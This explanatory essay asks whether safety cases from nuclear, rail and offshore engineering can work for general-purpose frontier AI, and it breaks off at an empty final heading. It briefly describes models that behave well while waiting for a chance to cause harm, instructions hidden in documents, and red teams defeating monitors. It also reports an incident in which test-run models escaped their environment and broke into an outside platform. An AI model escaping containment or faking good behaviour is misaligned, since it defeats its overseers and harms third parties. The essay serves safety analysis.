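# Whether Safety Cases Can Work for General-Purpose Frontier AI

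## What a safety case is, and what general-purpose AI changes

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for decades for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, above all in Britain, and usually before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as licensing a plant. Since 2023, researchers, governments and AI companies have proposed the same method for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. People disagree about whether the method can work for these models, and much of the disagreement is about what properties a system must have for a safety case to cover it.

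### The parts of a safety case

Later authors rely on wording from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe in one particular application and environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

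The scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds: what the system consists of, who can use it and how, and which later changes the case still covers. For a self-driving car, the operational design domain covers much of this by stating the conditions in which the car is designed to operate.

The objectives define what "safe enough" means. In Buhl and colleagues' example for an AI model, the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a thousand people must stay below one in ten million. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% over the whole period of deployment as its example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. Both figures are only illustrations, but for a one-year deployment they differ by a factor of ten thousand, which suggests that the choice of target was far from settled.

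The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence, which may be test results, calculations, expert judgement or records of how people built the system. An argument is structured as a tree whose root is the top-level claim, the statement about safety that the whole case is meant to establish. The narrower claims below it together imply it, and the evidence sits below those claims. At every branch, a reviewer checks whether the lower claims imply the upper one and whether the evidence supports the lower claims. Good test results or a list of good practices that the developer followed are not enough for a safety case, because the developer must still explain why they show that the outcome is acceptable. Until the developer does so, the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe.

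Safety engineers can rarely prove claims of this kind. Evidence supports a claim, but a further fact may undermine that support. Engineers call such a fact a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Good practice is to look for defeaters before an accident reveals them.

Even if every claim in a safety case is true, some risk remains. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out the terms safety engineers use to describe it. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Engineers first try to remove a hazard, then to make the harm less likely or less severe. The risk that is left is called residual risk, and a named duty holder must either accept it or spend more to reduce it. British law requires the operator to keep reducing risk until the cost of the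 next step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This test comes from a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee.

### Where the method came from

Sujan, Habli and colleagues reviewed practice in six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016). They write that a 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site in north-west England led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licences for nuclear plants and with them the duty to produce a safety case. Feakins and colleagues date the formal start of safety cases to 1965.

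Other industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters. Many had treated safety as obeying design rules, but a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to suspect that a company could obey every rule without examining whether its plant was safe. In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations requiring this came in 1992. The King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988 helped bring about safety cases on the railways. Privatisation then split the network among many companies, and the railway regulations of 1994 used safety cases partly to coordinate those companies.

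The legal duty came before the explicit tree of claims. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the tree to work in the 1990s at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard. That work drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday reasoning and produced the two diagram notations still in use.

### A worked example: the train door

A door interlock is an electrical circuit that confirms that all of a train's doors are closed. *Train door incident on the West Coast Main Line, 19 July 2011* (2011), a bulletin from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes a typical one. Small switches sense the position of each door. The driver cannot apply power or release the brakes until every switch registers "closed". If a door opens while the train is moving, the power cuts out and the brakes come on.

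Suppose an engineer has to argue that this is safe enough on one class of train, in passenger service, on its normal maintenance schedule, with the interlock in circuit. A simplified case might run as follows.

- Top-level claim: passengers will not fall from a moving train through an open door more often than the agreed limit allows.
  - Claim 1: the train cannot start while a door is open. Evidence: the wiring diagram, and a test in which a fitter holds each door open in turn while a driver calls for power.
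  - Claim 2: if a door opens on the move, the train stops. Evidence: brake trials.
  - Claim 3: a dead switch or a cut wire has the same effect as an open door, so that a fault stops the train. Evidence: an analysis of how each component can fail.
  - Claim 4: there is no other way to end up with an open door on a moving train. Evidence: a log of known hazards and the record of past accidents.

On 22 August 2019, a train from London to Southend ran 16 miles with a door open, at up to about 80 miles an hour, while the driver's indicator showed every door closed. RAIB's *Door open in traffic between Shenfield and Hockley stations, 22 August 2019* (2019) traces the failure to the two screws joining one door leaf to the drive, which had worked loose and fallen out. The switch sensed the piston rod that drives the doors, and without the screws the rod moved to its closed position while the leaf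 stayed where it was. This is a defeater for Claim 1, even though the argument looked solid. The fitter's test would have succeeded on any door with its screws in place, but it supported a claim about the rod when the case needed one about the door. A diligent reviewer could have found the gap, since the same design of door had failed in much the same way on another class of train in 1998.

A safety case can also fail because the conditions in its stated scope don't hold in operation. RAIB's *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019) concerns a type of London Underground train that staff could drive with the interlock bypassed and no audible warning. A safety case that covers the train only "with the interlock in circuit" depends on someone making sure of that every day.

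A third incident illustrates residual risk. In January 2022 a passenger at a London station put her hand between closing doors and it was trapped. She had to run beside the moving train for about 20 metres until it stopped, and was reportedly unhurt. RAIB's *Passenger trapped in doors and dragged at Wood Street station, north-east London* (2022) explains that the doors on that train reopen reliably only for objects at least 30 millimetres thick. The doors met the operator's standards when engineers tested them afterwards. The circuit does not remove the risk of a thin object being trapped in a closed door, so the operator has the driver take a last look along the platform. This driver saw the passenger but took the interlock light to mean that she could not be trapped.

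These failures do not count heavily against the method, because the operator, Greater Anglia, was able to look for the same fault on its other trains and correct it. After the Southend incident, it checked the 480 doorways on its refurbished trains of that class, found at least one screw that seemed loose in 60 or more of them, and retightened all the screws. It could do so because four of the safety case's assumptions held. The design was fixed, so a fault in one bracket was informative about all the others. The use was known, since doors open at platforms and stay shut between them. The list of hazards was short and based partly on more than a century of railway accidents. Finally, engineers could use physics to predict how the parts would behave. The train's owner had specified a torque of 22 newton metres for the screws, the maker of the washers recommended 29, and the operator settled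 on 25. Calculation and measurement can narrow a disagreement of this kind.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

A frontier AI model falls short on each of the four.

- Fixed design: developers and customers go on changing a model after its release, through further training and through new software built around it.
- Known use: anyone with an account can put the model to open-ended use, and Buhl and colleagues think it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario one by one.
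- A list of hazards: Feakins and colleagues find it still unclear which hazardous events the developer of a frontier model ought to identify.
- Physics that predicts behaviour: nobody understands the mechanism of these models well enough to work out from their parameters, as an engineer does from a drawing, what they will do in a new situation.

The gaps are matters of degree, and an author can work around some of them. Buhl and colleagues handle the changing design by adding a margin to their sketch, which allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, plus some additional training. Once the model has used up the margin, the developer must write a new case. They also suggest cases for particular applications instead of general release, which would narrow the range of uses at some commercial cost. The missing theory is harder to work around. AISI, the British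 government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that a developer drafting a case for much more advanced models would have to assume the results of experiments that nobody had yet run.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments open to an AI developer into four kinds, and most later work on the subject uses their names.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting. A red team, people whose job is to think like an attacker, first lists the ways in which users or the model itself could bring about a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plans. The developer trains the model specifically to do those tasks and, if it still fails, infers that the capability is absent. This inference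 is sound only if the training would have brought out a hidden ability, the model will stay incapable while in use, and the red team is roughly as inventive as the people it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues single out the last condition as hard to justify, since no team will think of everything that users may later build around a model.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model is capable of causing the harm but argues that safeguards around it prevent the harm. The structure is the same, except that the red team now has to get past monitoring, restricted access and any other safeguards. The developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model are pursuing the most effective harmful strategy available to them. The train door case is also a control argument, because the train is able to move with a door open and a circuit prevents it from doing so.

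In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model will reliably not cause the harm even where it could. The developer evaluates the model's behaviour across many situations, then argues that it will behave the same way in use. This second step may fail because conditions in use differ from those in testing, or because some inputs that trigger disastrous behaviour are too rare to appear in a test but common enough to appear among millions of users. The model might also behave well only while it waits for an opportunity to do harm. Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling this out would probably require fundamental research advances. Door engineering has nothing comparable, and the closest thing on a railway is the trust an operator places in its drivers.

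A deference argument relies on other AI systems' judgement that a system is safe. This judgement counts as evidence if the AI advisers assess safety at least as reliably as human experts do and give their honest best judgement. The second condition requires the advisers to be trustworthy, so a deference argument faces every difficulty of a trustworthiness argument, applied to the advisers.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the four arguments in this order as models grew more powerful. Only inability makes the missing list of uses noted above nearly harmless, because a model that cannot do the damage anywhere cannot do it in an unforeseen application. Once a model crosses the capability threshold, the developer can no longer use that argument and has to know much more about where the model runs, who is using it and how it will behave. The support for the later arguments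 was thin in 2024. Clymer and colleagues rated their example arguments for practicality, strength and fitness for very powerful systems, and none received the top rating on all three.

### Three senses of "work"

People who ask whether safety cases can work for AI may mean different things. They may be asking whether a case justifies confidence that the system is safe, whether writing it improves the developer's decisions, or whether a regulator can enforce it.

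On confidence, critics most often cite as a warning the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in September 2006. Leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) called the loss a pure technical failure. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review, which Haddon-Cave had led, found that such cases had helped to create a "culture of paper safety". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* repeats the phrase as a warning to that industry.

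Lord Cullen cared most about better decisions. He wanted the safety case primarily to assure operators themselves that they had been systematic, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. Habli and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from the work of producing the case, which pushes engineers to understand their own system. If so, a tool that generated the document automatically would defeat its purpose. Feakins and colleagues complain that much of the AI literature treats the case as something to write once the model exists, when the decisions it might have improved have already been made.

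The nuclear industry has the clearest model of enforcement. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, applies a licence condition that requires operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Enforcing this requirement depends on judging whether a case is adequate. Sujan and colleagues found that in many of the sectors they reviewed the criteria for accepting a case were poorly defined, and that regulators had too few people able to judge one.

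Industries have used safety cases for a long time, but the evidence that they improve safety is weak. Sujan and colleagues found that industries adopted them because making the reasoning explicit seemed clearly better than leaving it implicit. They found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Airliners have extremely low accident rates, and their certification does not require a safety case. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for their value poor, but add that hardly any safety activity has better evidence.

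A safety case can succeed in one sense and fail in another. The Ministry of Defence required safety cases for its aircraft and obtained one for the Nimrod, but the confidence in that aircraft's safety was misplaced. Conversely, a developer may try to write an inability argument, find that it cannot show that its training would have brought out a hidden capability, and hold the model back. That developer has no case to show a regulator and has justified no confidence in the model, but it has made a better decision than it would have without trying.

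## The argument for goal-based safety cases in AI regulation

Under goal-based regulation, a government sets a safety outcome and leaves each developer of frontier AI to show, usually in a safety case, that its model achieves it. A government can instead prescribe what developers do, such as which tests they run and which safeguards they install. The fullest argument for goal-based regulation of frontier AI, made by Buhl and colleagues, has five premises.

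1. Nobody can yet write adequate detailed rules for frontier models.
2. Rules would soon be out of date, and changing them is slow.
3. Developers know more than regulators, so they should carry the burden of working out what makes a model safe.
4. The developers are few and can bear the cost.
5. Safety cases have served other high-risk industries.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that a regulator should require developers to argue that they have achieved a given safety outcome, and let them choose the steps. They don't claim this for every industry, and their point-by-point comparison with rules that prescribe the steps is fairly even.

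| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Hard to specify; may lock in poor practice | The developer picks methods that suit the system |
| Innovation | No reason to do more than the rule asks | New methods can count, but the regulator has to review them |
| Responsibility | The regulator must identify good practice | The developer must identify it |
| Transparency | Public and short enough for outsiders to check | Often long, technical and partly secret |
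| Consistency | The same test for everyone | Depends on the regulator's judgement |
| Cost to the developer | Usually lower, with more legal certainty | Usually higher |
| Cost to the regulator | High when writing the rules, lower when checking | High at every review |

Other considerations don't clearly favour either approach. A precise rule may leave a loophole and a lenient reviewer may pass a bad safety case, and it is unclear which a reluctant company would find easier to exploit. It is also unclear which approach is more vulnerable to regulatory capture. Buhl and colleagues come down in favour of safety cases because of the state of the industry. They list conditions that favour safety cases, such as scarce knowledge and few developers, and in 2024 they thought most of these were likely to hold for frontier AI. They were less sure that frontier AI is risky enough to justify the extra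 cost, since experts disagree about that.

They also do not argue for purely goal-based regulation. A regulator could keep specific rules for risks it understands well, and could turn good practices found through safety cases into rules for later models of similar capability. Clymer and colleagues had suggested something similar, and Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases are supposed to stay flexible and should not become fixed standards. This objection seems weak, because once regulators know that a practice works for a class of models, they can write an adequate rule for that class and have much less reason to prefer a safety case.

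Researchers at the AI Security Institute argue for a more modest use of safety cases. In *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) present the safety case as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers and to support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made in 2024. In a companion post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say they think safety cases are currently most useful for decisions inside companies. For example, if someone posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) on social media, the company's response team could check the safety case to see whether it already allowed for this and whether the existing safeguards are enough. This use does not require a regulator, only that writing the reasoning down leads to better decisions.

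### Whether anyone can write the rules

Buhl and colleagues argue with good reason that detailed rules are hard to write. Frontier models have no standard design, and no theory predicts their behaviour, so a regulator has little to base a rule on. AISI adds that safety cases can accommodate developers' different approaches to safety, because each developer tailors its case to its own model.

Suppose a legislature in 2024 had required a fixed set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Such tests support only an inability argument. If the law listed nothing else, the regulator would have no way to judge a control or trustworthiness argument for a more capable model. A goal such as a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe would still apply, whichever argument the developer made.

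However, a developer writing a safety case needs the same missing knowledge as a regulator writing rules. If the regulator cannot say which tests would be enough, the developer probably can't either. The companion post admits that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". The open problems it lists include how to word the top-level claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far evaluation results generalise.

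Habli and colleagues describe the McDermid Square, a diagram from the Ministry of Defence's 2007 standard. It shows that the less familiar the problem and the solution are, the more extensive the argument and evidence need to be, and the more independent the scrutiny. By that measure, a frontier model needs one of the most demanding safety cases anyone has attempted, but the field has unusually little evidence to support one.

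The presumption that a system is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise favours safety cases in a way that the difficulty of writing rules does not by itself. A developer can comply with an inadequate rule and release a dangerous model, whereas a model with an inadequate safety case stays unreleased, provided that the reviewer notices the inadequacy and has the power to stop the release.

How quickly rules become outdated depends on how a government makes them. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, explicitly lets developers use alternative methods if the certifier agrees, even though people usually call it prescriptive. The US Federal Aviation Administration treats conformance with the standard as an acceptable way to satisfy the agency's regulations. AI rules built this way would last longer than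 a statute with a list of tests.

A safety case also goes out of date. Buhl and colleagues want developers to update theirs at regular intervals or in response to events such as a new jailbreak. The advantage is that the developer, who has the latest facts, can revise the safety case without waiting for a legislature.

### Who knows enough, and who pays

Developers know more than regulators about frontier models. Expertise is concentrated in the companies, they learn of new capabilities first, and Buhl and colleagues think some of what they know would be hard to convey even under a duty to report it. But to write an adequate safety case, a developer has to know enough about its system, not just more than the regulator, and Buhl and colleagues say that even developers lack a mechanistic understanding of their systems. Giving developers the burden assigns the work to those who know most, but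 it doesn't supply the science that everyone lacks.

A regulator still needs experts under a goal-based approach. Writing good rules takes expertise, but so does judging each safety case a developer submits. Buhl and colleagues describe the need for a capable review body as a core lesson from other industries. They want this body to understand both frontier AI and risk assessment, to have powers to gather information, and to have access to the model. They expect that a government may have to pay unusually high salaries to staff it. Without such staff, a regulator would be reviewing an argument from a better-informed developer that wants permission to release its product, which leaves ample room for motivated reasoning.

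The small number of frontier AI developers helps most here. *Lessons from the North Sea*, a critique of bringing safety cases to American offshore drilling, counts 55 to 60 American inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or roughly 60 facilities each, and concludes that even a minimally effective regime would need orders of magnitude more inspectors. In frontier AI, 16 companies had committed by 2024 to publishing safety frameworks, their company-wide policies for managing risk. An agency could plausibly get to know 16 companies well, though its workload would depend on how many models and updates they release.

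Buhl and colleagues separate what companies spend on managing risk from what they spend on documenting it. A company that already manages its risks to a high standard pays only for the records and the written argument, and templates could make those cheaper. If a safety case costs a company much more than that, the company was probably not meeting the standard before. This argument is fair for firms that can afford to train frontier models, but would be less fair if training became cheap enough that small firms also had to produce safety cases. Buhl and colleagues were unsure that the number of developers would stay low.

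### The record in other industries

Decades of use in nuclear power, oil and rail prove that regulators can run a system of safety cases. Few people have tried to find out whether such a system makes anyone safer, and its long use does not prove that it does.

The main attempt is a report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*. An assurance case extends a safety case to other critical properties, such as security. The report identifies seven claims that people make for the method, including that it is more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocates responsibility better and offers an efficient path to certification. According to Habli and colleagues, the results rest entirely on a literature review and interviews with practitioners, and the literature contained very little systematic empirical work. *How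 Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) also draws on interviews, with nine practitioners.

Practitioners are often positive about safety cases, and they see details that outsiders miss. But Habli and colleagues point out that even in the worst case, producing a safety case gives engineers the impression that the work is valuable. Researchers cannot use interviews to distinguish that impression from a real benefit.

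University of Aberdeen academics led a study of North Sea safety because they had found "very little" empirical evidence linking the reforms after Piper Alpha to better offshore safety, the trade publication Energy Voice reported. They found that accidental releases of oil and gas fell significantly across the industry between 1995 and 2011, after controlling for other factors. That decline is consistent with safety cases working, but the study covers no years before the safety case regulations, which took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE, the British workplace safety regulator. Better equipment, or the memory of the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha, might also have produced the decline.

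The evidence for prescriptive rules is no better than the evidence for safety cases, so on evidence alone a regulator has little reason to prefer either approach. Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, find little compelling evidence that software safety standards work, even in aviation, which has an excellent safety record. Developers who follow a standard might build safe aircraft because they are careful, not because of the standard. Serious accidents are often too rare to measure a standard's effect on them. A standard that suited older systems might also do worse with more complex or autonomous ones. The same could be true of safety cases, which is a reason for caution in citing their use for reactors and trains as a precedent for AI.

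Habli and colleagues sketch a useful study of airborne software that would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would assess how well engineers come to understand how software failures contribute to hazards, then track safety events over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer and more rigorous argument could plausibly make very little difference for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner but reduce safety events when software taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If so, safety cases help most with unfamiliar systems, which would be encouraging for AI. This is only a hypothesis, and Habli and colleagues were unsure whether industry could be persuaded to pay to test it.

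### What AI researchers have borrowed

Feakins and colleagues raise a different objection to the appeal to other industries. As they reconstruct it, the argument is that safety-critical industries use safety cases and offer techniques that people can transfer to frontier AI, so developers should use safety cases for frontier AI. If nobody transfers the techniques, their availability is irrelevant to the argument, and developers are only presenting some evidence at release and calling it a safety case.

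Feakins and colleagues mainly object that, in much of the AI literature, work on the safety case starts only once the model exists, whereas in established practice it starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that not crashing in tests is only part of the argument for their safety. The equivalent for AI might be to change the training data so that a model learns less about weapons, or to consider the dangers of an architecture whose reasoning is hard to follow before building it.

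Their smaller criticisms include that, in one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. They also criticise Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems, when one might expect them to matter more as systems become more powerful.

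AI researchers may partly be copying what engineers actually do. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists after-the-fact assurance among the weaknesses of current safety case practice, along with confirmation bias and treating the safety case as paperwork. The method that Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to adopt is established best practice, but older industries do not always follow it.

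One proposal for repairing AI safety cases has the developer argue separately, for each hazardous event, about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. In its example, the event is a model helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model gets this capability from its training data, which is too vast for the developer to remove every relevant passage. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, adds another safeguard for the requests that still succeed, and names someone to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

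Other techniques are harder to apply to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. The British test of gross disproportion, which they suggest eases the problem, does not do so if taken literally, because no finite cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss and the developer could never stop spending. A regulator would first have to put a finite value on the loss.

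The objection weakens the appeal to other industries more than it weakens the argument as a whole. The reasons for flexibility, and for placing the burden on the party that knows most, don't depend on other industries having used safety cases. Buhl and colleagues also keep some of the older practice, telling developers to start the safety case when they plan a training run and to keep updating it after release. A closer copy would also rely on the weak evidence for that practice. Habli co-wrote both this objection and the paper that calls that evidence poor.

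### When nobody can write an adequate case

A critic might accept all five premises and still object that a law requiring safety cases would demand the impossible, because nobody knows how to write an adequate one for much more advanced systems. Buhl and colleagues reply that developers should then not deploy those systems. In their view, nobody should deploy a sufficiently advanced model without reasonable confidence that its risk is acceptable, and they find it hard to imagine having that confidence without being able to write down the reasons. On this view, the requirement works as intended when it blocks the release of a model because nobody knows how to write an adequate safety case for it.

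The reply is logically sound but assumes that someone can and will block the release. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses the operator to build or run the facility. Buhl and colleagues also discuss weaker arrangements. A government could require developers to submit safety cases without giving the regulator power to penalise them or restrict deployment, or a regulator could consult a safety case afterwards to judge whether the developer had been negligent. In both arrangements, a developer with an inadequate case can still release its model, though the prospect of liability might deter it. If only the company itself uses the safety case, blocking a release depends on whether its executives accept a refusal from their own reviewers while competitors keep releasing models.

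Even a power to license would not be enough. The reviewer would have to recognise an inadequate case, and a refusal in one country would do little about a model that someone else released in another. The government would have to keep refusing until the science could support an adequate case, perhaps for years, with a great deal of money at stake. Blocking deployment would also not stop a developer from using a dangerous model in-house.

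Buhl and colleagues' advice on timing raises a further difficulty. They tell decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, and they accept that regulators may want to delay using them until they can tell developers clearly what they expect. This is sensible, but until then regulators need some other power to hold back a dangerous model. As an interim measure, Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators collect safety cases to gain experience, and receive stronger powers only if evidence appears that future models pose serious risks. Such a regulator could receive an inadequate safety case and have no power to stop the release.

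## Drawing the system boundary when uses are open-ended

A developer cannot write a safety case, and a regulator cannot judge one, without knowing which system it covers and under what conditions. Engineers therefore define a system boundary, which separates what the case treats as the system from what it treats as the surroundings, and an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system is designed for. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) calls drawing the boundary the first step of safety assurance and explains that designers usually put the parts they control inside it and treat everything else as the environment.

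### A car on a motorway

The operational design domain comes from automated driving. Suppose a company builds a car that drives itself on motorways, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 100 kilometres an hour. Its cameras, driving software, steering and brakes are inside the system boundary. The road surface, the weather and the other drivers are outside. The company is not responsible for a drunk driver in the next lane, but it must estimate how often the car will encounter one and show that the car can drive safely when it does.

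Long describes two ways of getting the boundary wrong. If it is too small, designers miss parts they are responsible for, and nobody addresses the risks from those parts. If it is too large, designers have to address risks they cannot control. Suppose the car calls a remote operator whenever its software is stuck. A boundary that leaves out the operator is too small, because nobody will check how quickly operators respond. A boundary around the whole motorway is too large, because the company would have to promise that other drivers will not crash.

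Engineers need both the boundary and the domain before they can put a figure on risk. Roughly:

risk per hour = the sum, over all conditions, of (share of hours spent in that condition) × (chance of harm per hour in that condition)

The operational design domain lists the conditions, and the boundary determines whose failures the company has to count. Suppose a car has one serious crash in ten million hours on dry roads and one in a hundred thousand hours in snow. If it spends one hour in a hundred in snow, its overall risk roughly doubles. An engineer who doesn't know whether the car will be driven in snow can't tell which figure is right. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund and Thorsén, 2025) therefore ties the safety claim to the intended context.

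The conditions can include rules as well as physical circumstances. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents safe, describes a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor, though hospital policy bars it from doing so at certain hours. Once a robot leaves its domain, none of the later guarantees hold, even if it can physically manage the task. The proposal therefore includes a check during operation that the robot is still in its domain. A car can run a similar check because it can measure its speed and detect rain.

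### Four candidates for "the system"

Everyone roughly agrees where a car ends. For a general-purpose model there are at least four candidates, each of which contains the one before.

The narrowest boundary is the weights, the trained parameters that the developer stores as a file. The file is well defined and stays the same unless someone trains the model further. But it does nothing until someone runs it, and what it can do then depends on the software around it. *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the same weights, scored 62% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 under one arrangement for managing memory and 98% under another. The article borrows the idea of a reaction norm from biology, where it describes how the same genes produce different results in different environments, and suggests plotting a model's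 ability against its surroundings instead of giving it one score. If the boundary is drawn around the weights, filters, monitoring and account checks fall outside it, so the developer can't count them as evidence of safety and nobody examines whether they work. The developer would also have to show that the weights are safe in every set-up that anyone might build, which is impossible unless the model is too weak to do the harm in any of them.

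The developer could instead include the safeguards and the interface people use to access the model, as Buhl and colleagues do in their example scope. They specify a network with a trillion parameters, the data and computing power used to train it, further training on human feedback, access for anyone with a free online account, and an AI assistant that flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a staff member. The developer controls all of this, so the boundary fits Long's description.

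Anything customers connect to the model is still outside the system boundary. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* describes a hypothetical charity whose AI agent reads donor records, queries a database and sends emails, with an instruction not to disclose confidential information. Whether the agent leaks a donor's details depends on both the model and the permissions the charity gave it, so testing the model alone does not test the charity's system. The developer can tell customers what it has assumed about their set-ups, but it cannot vouch for how the charity configures its database.

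A system boundary that includes the model's tools, memory and the other agents it works with covers these risks. The keynote talk *From Models to Systems* describes how they accumulate. When the model receives only a prompt, someone may induce it to produce something harmful. Once it reads documents, someone can hide instructions in them. Once software chains its actions together, a series of steps that each look plausible may be unsafe as a whole.

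Clymer and colleagues call a system of this size the macrosystem and offer a method for assessing it. Developers divide it into subsystems, such as an agent together with the classifier that monitors its outputs, and argue that each is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself. They then make the same argument about interactions between subsystems. This work grows quickly as subsystems are added, since ten subsystems form 45 pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more.

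Developers may also be wrong about which groups exist. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) discusses an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the test runs independent, but they pooled their discoveries through shared internal software. A safety case for a single run would have left the other runs outside the boundary. Autio asks whether "the agent" was the weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, the whole cluster, or some larger organisation of people and models, and notes that each answer gives a developer something different to fix. Even a boundary around the whole cluster leaves out the people who set its permissions and read its logs. And no developer can answer for all the websites, documents and other companies' agents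 that its own agents will meet.

The widest candidate boundary adds the developer's organisation, including the staff who respond to alerts, the executives who approve a release and the contractors who build the tests. Safeguards depend on these people, much as the door interlock on the Jubilee line depended on staff not bypassing it. Customers, competitors and thieves remain outside. This boundary makes the case harder to support, because the case then includes claims about how executives will behave under commercial pressure a year from now. There is no test for those claims comparable to the one for the interlock, which is to hold a train door open while a driver calls for power.

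The parts of a car that its maker controls include most of what the maker could change to prevent a crash. For a general-purpose model, some causes of harm are outside the developer's control, and these may include a customer's database or a stranger's web page. Long's description draws the boundary where the designer's control ends, while Autio asks whether the boundary contains the causes that matter. No single boundary serves both purposes, but the kind of safety argument the developer makes can narrow the choice. An inability argument has to cover the weights together with the best surrounding software that anyone is likely to build. A control argument has to cover every safeguard it relies on, including the people who operate it, such as a monitoring team.

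Long goes further, arguing that anyone who applies safety engineering to advanced AI immediately runs into the unsolved scientific problems of agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is and how it reasons. This seems right about a cluster of communicating copies, where it is unclear what counts as one agent. It is less convincing about the charity's database, where the problem is the lack of an agreement about who is responsible.

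### Why nobody can list the conditions of use

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the operational design domain from vehicles to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that without one, the risk of general models had been intractable to evaluate because they have so many applications.

A developer can define the domain of a narrow application built on a general model, though this often takes some work. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes a language model that reads a text about someone flipping a coin and has to keep track of the flips. Its domain is texts with at most two flips, so anyone can check whether a text is inside it by counting. Similarly, a request for a cake recipe is outside the domain of an assistant that troubleshoots internet connections.

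For a general assistant, requests about cake recipes, internet connections and chemistry homework all fall inside the system boundary. A developer could define the boundary as "any text, from any account holder", which would be accurate but exclude nothing. A more specific list of uses is hard to write because requests don't vary along a few measurable dimensions, as road conditions do. Khlaaf acknowledged that someone would have to devise a new taxonomy for them. A maintenance engineer and someone who wants to damage a water pump may also ask the same question about how its controller works, and the difference in their purposes lies outside the conversation. After release, users also find uses that the developer never thought of, and these are a large part of a general model's value.

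Another approach is to derive the domain from data alone. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) presents a mathematical method for doing this, aimed at fields such as aviation, which always produces a bounded domain. If a developer applied such a method to a chatbot's logs, the resulting domain would describe how people had used the model so far. To stay inside it, the model would have to refuse anything new.

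Khlaaf argues that developers should stop making claims about general use and instead assess the risk of each intended application. In Khlaaf's view, the idea that they must first evaluate a model for every conceivable task goes against established safety practice. Buhl and colleagues treat Khlaaf's approach only as a fallback. They do not think a safety case needs a specific use, since its context can be a wide release in which many people use the model however they like. They also think a broad scope benefits society as well as the developer, if anyone can assure safety across it. Which view is right depends on whether a developer can find a substitute for a list of uses.

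### Substitutes for the list

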